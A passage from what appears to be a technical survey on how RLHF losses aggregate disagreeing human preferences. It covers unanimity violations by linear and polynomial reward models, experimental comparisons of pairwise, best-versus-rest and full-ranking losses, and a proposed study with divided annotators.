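The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss and the hinge loss. Fitting with these losses can also produce an order that contradicts a consistent majority order. In the example, the majority order is N, M, H, G, but the fitted order is N, M, G, H.

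Training on majority verdicts recovers the majority order whenever a linear reward can produce it. But sometimes no linear reward can, so the method has to reverse at least one majority, and the verdicts don't show which majorities are unanimous. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that every linear method using only majority verdicts can therefore violate unanimity. The Kemeny rule can too when it is limited to orders that a linear reward can produce.

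The paper's solution adds unanimous preferences as fixed constraints. Among the responses that can come first without breaking a constraint, it picks the one that wins the most head-to-head contests, then repeats this for second place and so on. The constraints never conflict, since any annotator's ranking satisfies them all. In the example, the method ranks the responses N, M, H, G. It needs enough labels per pair to identify majorities and unanimous preferences. It also solves a series of linear programs instead of minimizing a loss, so it would not fit easily into ordinary reward training.

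### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model is not enough on its own to fix this problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct a set of responses on which the fitted reward contradicts a unanimous preference. The construction needs 4 responses for linear rewards, 8 for quadratic ones and 14 for cubic ones. It places the disputed responses so that only one polynomial of the allowed degree gives them their ideal rewards, and that polynomial decreases in a direction that every voter likes.

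A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed number of units, two or more, the failure can occur if the size of the parameters is suitably limited. The number of responses in this construction grows with the cube of the number of units, from 27 for two units to 1,683 for ten and about 1.5 billion for a thousand. Smaller examples may exist, but for large networks this one is far from any real dataset.

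Changing the data can help where a more flexible model doesn't. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that a linear reward matches every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, and at least two voters have different preferences. With such balanced data, a voter's loss depends only on the size of the reward's weights and how closely their direction matches that of the voter's preferences. If a change that every voter liked lowered the reward, turning the weights towards that change would reduce every voter's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

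Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. In the example with G, H, M and N, this alone puts H above G, but it also puts M above N, although two of the three annotators prefer N. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that conflicts with the majority order can remain even under ideal conditions, and they question whether following the majority is always desirable. In this example, M has 6 points more warmth than N and only 0.1 less detail, so many developers would probably prefer M as a compromise.

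Balancing the directions is harder than equalizing the lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking which directions dominate the data, then giving rare ones more weight or collecting more comparisons in those directions.

No one knows whether large reward models have this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A large network can fit the training responses almost as if it could set each one's reward independently, which should preserve unanimous preferences among those responses. Unanimous preferences about new responses are not protected in this way, because the rewards of new responses still depend on shared parameters. If training also changes the features, the directions and lengths of the comparisons change too, so a dataset that was balanced at the start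 may not stay balanced.

Developers could test for the problem with data like MultiPref by taking pairs that the reward model has not seen and on which all four annotators agreed, then counting how often the model scores the rejected response higher. A high count could be due to shared parameters, or the model might not have learned enough. Comparing pairs whose responses differ in common ways with pairs whose responses differ in rare ways would help to separate the two explanations.

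## Whether the choice changes trained models

In the running example, changing the loss changes the winner. Experiments on language models are less conclusive, because the losses also differ in how much of the data they use, how long they take to train, and how sensitive they are to settings unrelated to voting.

### Training on five ranked responses

Tang and Feng compared pairwise, best-only and top-k training on about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The model being trained wrote five responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked them. Pairwise training used only the best and worst responses. Best-only training used all five responses and which one ranked first, while top-k training used all five and the top two in order.

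They tested the trained models on two public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and uses answers from an older GPT-4 model for comparison. The main judge was GPT-4.1-mini. Because AI judges tend to favour long answers, AlpacaEval also reports a win rate adjusted for length. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as win rates in percent, were:

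| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 20.9 | – |
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | – | 11.5 |
| Best-versus-rest | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 3.5 |
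| Mallows-type, best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 | 1.5 |
| Mallows-type, best only | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 | 3.5 |
| Mallows-type, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 | 3.5 |

The best-versus-rest loss beat ordinary DPO by 8 points on the raw AlpacaEval score but by only 0.1 points after the adjustment for length, so most of the 8-point lead probably came from longer answers.

Tang and Feng conclude that training on the top two generally works better than training on the favourite alone. Their results support this for the Mallows-type loss, but with Plackett-Luce, adding the second choice slightly lowered both AlpacaEval scores and left Arena-Hard about the same. Longer rankings didn't help. The Mallows-type loss scored 53.0% on raw AlpacaEval with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the full ranking of five.

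With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the advantage of the ranked losses disappeared. Ordinary DPO scored 25.9% and the Mallows-type loss with the top two scored 25.8%. The highest score, 27.4%, went to a loss that used only two of the five responses. The 95% intervals of all the trained models overlap under this judge.

The poor result from training on all pairs is weak evidence against that objective. Ranking the top two of five responses gives seven pairs, and this run took nearly eight times as long as the run with one pair per prompt. This suggests that each pair was a separate training item, the arrangement that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. The seven pairs also leave out the three comparisons among the lowest three responses.

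Results for two other base models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, the Mallows-type loss with the top two beat DPO by 3.7 points on raw AlpacaEval but lost by 2.4 points after the length adjustment. On Mistral-7B, it won by 18 points on raw AlpacaEval and by 6 after the adjustment, but nearly tied on Arena-Hard, 16.9% to 16.8%. These comparisons change both the loss and the amount of ranking data, so they don't isolate the effect of either.

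The standard errors for raw AlpacaEval are about 1.7 points, which is roughly what sampling 805 questions would produce on its own. We can therefore learn little from them about how much a model's score would change if the researchers trained it again.

### Conflicting results

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, got a different result for the best-versus-rest loss. They used UltraFeedback's original data, in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. On Arena-Hard, best-versus-rest scored 10.1% with Mistral-7B, compared with 12.7% for ordinary DPO, and 15.9% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.5%. Tang and Feng found a 3-point advantage for best-versus-rest on the same benchmark.

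Gupta and colleagues gave base models only a first round of instruction training and then used responses written by other models. Tang and Feng started from finished chat models and used those models' own responses. The results are closer on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. Best-versus-rest scored 0.4 points higher than DPO on Gupta and colleagues' Llama model and 0.1 points higher on Tang and Feng's, but 1.4 points lower on Mistral.

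Gupta and colleagues propose a method that accepts every response with an above-average score and raises their combined probability relative to the whole slate. The two models trained this way scored 13.2% and 18.4% on Arena-Hard, about the same as with DPO. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, both scored 18.4%, compared with 16.6% and 16.9% for DPO. The method still beat DPO on AlpacaEval when both had the same training time, so longer training doesn't explain the whole gain.

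Gupta and colleagues' larger gains with Llama-3-8B-Instruct are less informative. With fresh responses, their method reached 50.6% on raw AlpacaEval against 37.9% for DPO, but they copied the DPO score from another paper, so the two models may have learned from different responses or rankings. They also implemented a Plackett-Luce baseline and described an all-pairs one, but their main comparison doesn't list a score for either.

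Xie and colleagues tested more of the objectives on one set of data. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's four scored responses, using the average token probability as the reward:

| Loss | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best against one random other | 5.96 | 19.1% |
| Best against each of the others, separate terms | 5.84 | 5.1% |
| Best against all the others, one merged term | 6.16 | 21.6% |
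| All pairs, separate terms | 5.72 | 14.6% |
| All pairs, one merged term | 5.77 | 7.8% |
| Full ranking | 5.87 | 5.4% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that one good response is enough and that ordering the others doesn't help. But the lowest and highest Arena-Hard scores in the table both come from losses that compare the best response with all the others, and both losses amount to the same voting rule.

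We have already seen that the version with separate terms follows first-place shares when rewards can take any value. The merged version does too. Let $p_i$ be the share of annotators who rank response $i$ first on a slate of K, and let $u_i = K r_i - \sum_j r_j$. The averaged loss is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log \sigma(u_i), \qquad \text{where} \quad \sum_i u_i = 0.$$

At the minimum, $p_i\,(1 - \sigma(u_i))$ is the same for every response, so a response with more first places has a larger $u_i$ and a higher reward, which is plurality again. Merging the terms raised the Arena-Hard score from 5.1% to 21.6% without changing which response should win a vote, so a gap of that size between two other losses may also have nothing to do with voting.

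Using average token probability as the reward also limited the full-ranking loss. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the model could never give the first of four responses more than a 48% chance of being chosen, however clear the ranking. Xie and colleagues report one score per method without error estimates, and they tuned only the learning rate for their own losses.

Wu and colleagues found that the better loss can depend on model size. They trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback and measured how well each model's implicit rewards ordered the four responses to new prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model ordered 68% of pairs correctly when trained with the full-ranking loss and 66% when trained with pairwise DPO. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, DPO was ahead by half a percentage point. The test favored the full-ranking loss, which trained on complete rankings, while DPO trained on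 one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

When the training data was corrupted by moving a lower-ranked response to first place in every ranking, the full-ranking loss still ordered about 55% of pairs correctly with both models, while DPO fell to 52%, close to guessing. The full-ranking loss's advantage makes sense because the corrupted rankings still contained useful information about the order of the other responses.

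In a second experiment, the model wrote new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the correction for wrong labels, moving from slates of two responses to slates of four lowered the model's win rate against UltraFeedback's preferred answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate fell from 7.8% to 5.9% for the small model and from 25.0% to 23.8% for the large one. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger slates require finer distinctions, which the reward model makes less reliably. But they also cite work, including an earlier list-training method called LiPO, showing that the order of several responses contains useful information missing from isolated pairs.

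Other experiments change too many things at once to isolate the effect of the loss. In Mohsin and colleagues' experiment, the first stage used only best-versus-rest pairs and raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on the DeepMath problems from 64.2% to 66.1%. The second stage raised it to 69.8% but also added corrected solutions, so the larger gain isn't evidence that a different choice of pairs works better.

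### How fair the comparisons are

| Comparison | Source of the rankings | Test | Data for the pairwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Feng | Skywork reward model | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini as judges | Best and worst of five |
| Gupta and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-4 | GPT-4 models as judges | One pair from four responses |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Best and a random other of four |
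| Wu and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-4 | Agreement with GPT-4's rankings of new slates | One chosen and one rejected response |
| Katkuri and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Success at a simulated task | All pairs from the same rankings |

In most of these comparisons, the pairwise baseline used fewer responses than the other methods. This is a reasonable way to test whether a developer should use more of the available data, but it can't show which loss makes better use of the same data.

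In three of the five, the ranker and the judge were GPT-4 models. If GPT-4 has a bias, such as toward a certain format, a loss that trains this bias into the model more thoroughly will get a higher score, whether or not people like the answers. Tang and Feng avoided this by ranking responses with a separate reward model, but their results still changed with the judge.

Katkuri and colleagues ran the fairest comparison of the full-ranking and all-pairs losses, although they trained simulated robots instead of chatbots. They used the same number of rankings and the same slate sizes for both losses, trained every version five times, and measured success with the simulator's own criterion. Averaged over three tasks and three slate sizes, the robots succeeded 52% of the time with the full-ranking loss and 54% with the all-pairs loss.

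None of the nine matched comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The largest gap was in a button-pressing task with slates of five, where training with the full-ranking loss gave a 26% success rate and training with all pairs gave 7%. The p-value for this gap was 0.045 before correction and 0.405 after.

Longer rankings brought no clear benefit here either. A robot trained on four pairs per round succeeded 55% of the time on average. With four rankings of five images, which contain 40 pairwise comparisons, its average success rate was 54% using the full-ranking loss and 48% using all pairs.

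Five training runs are enough to show how unreliable a single one would be. When the researchers used only one ranking of three images per round, the success rates on a drawer-opening task were:

| Training run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-ranking | 0% | 65% | 15% | 85% | 80% | 49% |
| All-pairs | 0% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 55% |

A researcher would have concluded from the third run alone that all pairs is far better, and from the fourth alone the opposite. Fine-tuning a language model is probably more stable than training a robot from scratch, but finding out how much more stable requires repeating the training.

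Even five runs can miss large effects. With four rankings per round and slates of three, the all-pairs method was ahead by 9 points on the drawer task. Judging by the reported p-value, the gap needed to be about 29 points to reach significance.

### One ranker and no disagreement

In all the comparisons above, a single AI system ranked each slate. A reward model that gives every response a fixed score always ranks a slate in the same order. If 25 annotators all reported that order, then plurality, the Borda count and Condorcet's test would pick the same winner, and all three losses would give it the highest reward. Differences between the trained models must then come from something else, such as how efficiently each loss uses the data or how large its updates are.

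The ranker's own training may have involved a vote. If developers trained a reward model on comparisons from people who disagreed about which responses were better, they settled those disagreements in training it. Researchers who use its rankings to compare losses can't recover them.

Prompts that the model can't tell apart can still conflict, and different losses might resolve that conflict differently. But the prompts act as the voters here, so the result can't show which loss best serves a divided group of people.

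Wu and colleagues' corrupted rankings don't fill this gap, because they represent mistakes. The test treats agreement with the original order as correct, but in a divided population the people who gave the unusual rankings would deserve some weight.

A few experiments described earlier include disagreement, but none compares the three losses on the same rankings. Xu and colleagues' test with simulated annotators varied the slates but kept the same kind of loss. Kim and colleagues used people's film rankings to compare standard RLHF with Nash learning and proportional methods.

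### An experiment with divided annotators

A direct test would need several full rankings of the same slates from people who disagree. For example, 25 people could each rank four responses to each of 1,000 prompts. This would produce 25,000 rankings, about a ninth of the number of best-of-four choices that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected from annotators in five countries. Researchers should recruit people from groups they expect to disagree, have each person rank many slates, and repeat some slates a few days later to separate lasting preferences from noise.

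Before training any models, researchers could find each slate's winner under plurality, the Borda count, Condorcet's test and the Plackett-Luce fit. If the rules nearly always agree, developers with similar data can choose a loss based on its compute requirements and stability. If the rules often disagree, the slates on which they differ are the ones to examine after training. With 25 rankings, a preference share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a 13–12 majority is weak evidence about the wider population. It still gives a precise prediction about training, because all the losses would use the same 25 rankings.

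The researchers would then train the same starting model on the same rankings with the best-versus-rest, all-pairs and full-ranking losses. Each loss should get the same number of attempts at tuning the learning rate and β, and at least five final training runs. All the pairs from a slate should go in the same batch, as in InstructGPT's training.

Training with the same β can change models by different amounts. In the running example, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards is 0.51 for best-versus-rest, 0.27 for all pairs and 0.44 for the full ranking, so at equal β, best-versus-rest would change the model most. A fairer comparison would use models that have moved equally far from the reference model.

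A control condition could show how much of any difference is due to voting. Researchers would repeat the training on the same slates, but with rankings from one reward model instead of people. If best-versus-rest training still produced longer answers, for instance, disagreement between annotators could not be the cause.

The final test should use new prompts and new people from the same groups, and it should report each group separately. To see why, suppose that in the running example each trained model always writes the response its loss favours. If a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, the average scores are:

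| Loss and response | Ten who rank A first | Nine who rank B first | Six who rank C first | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-rest, A | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| All-pairs, B | 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Full-ranking, C | 0.70 | 0.78 | 2.00 | 1.04 |

The overall averages for B and C differ by only 0.04, but the scores within each group differ by 0.4 to 1.22. The overall average here is the Borda count on a different scale, so it was bound to favour the all-pairs loss.

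A win rate against a fixed reference answer has a similar problem. Against A, B wins 60% of the time and C wins 52%, so the all-pairs model looks better. Against B, C wins 52% and B can only tie with itself, so the full-ranking model looks better. The researchers should therefore use several reference answers and also compare the trained models directly.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in win rate between two models at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,570 independent judgements of each model. Three losses and three groups would require about 14,100 judgements, which could be spread over the repeated training runs. Repeated judgements from the same person are not fully independent, so researchers would need somewhat more.

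A cheaper first version could use language models as annotators and instruct them to hold different preferences, as Xu and colleagues did. The researchers could then set the size of each group and include slates on which the voting rules disagree. This would test whether the losses behave in a large network as the theory predicts, but finding out how often such slates occur would require human annotators.
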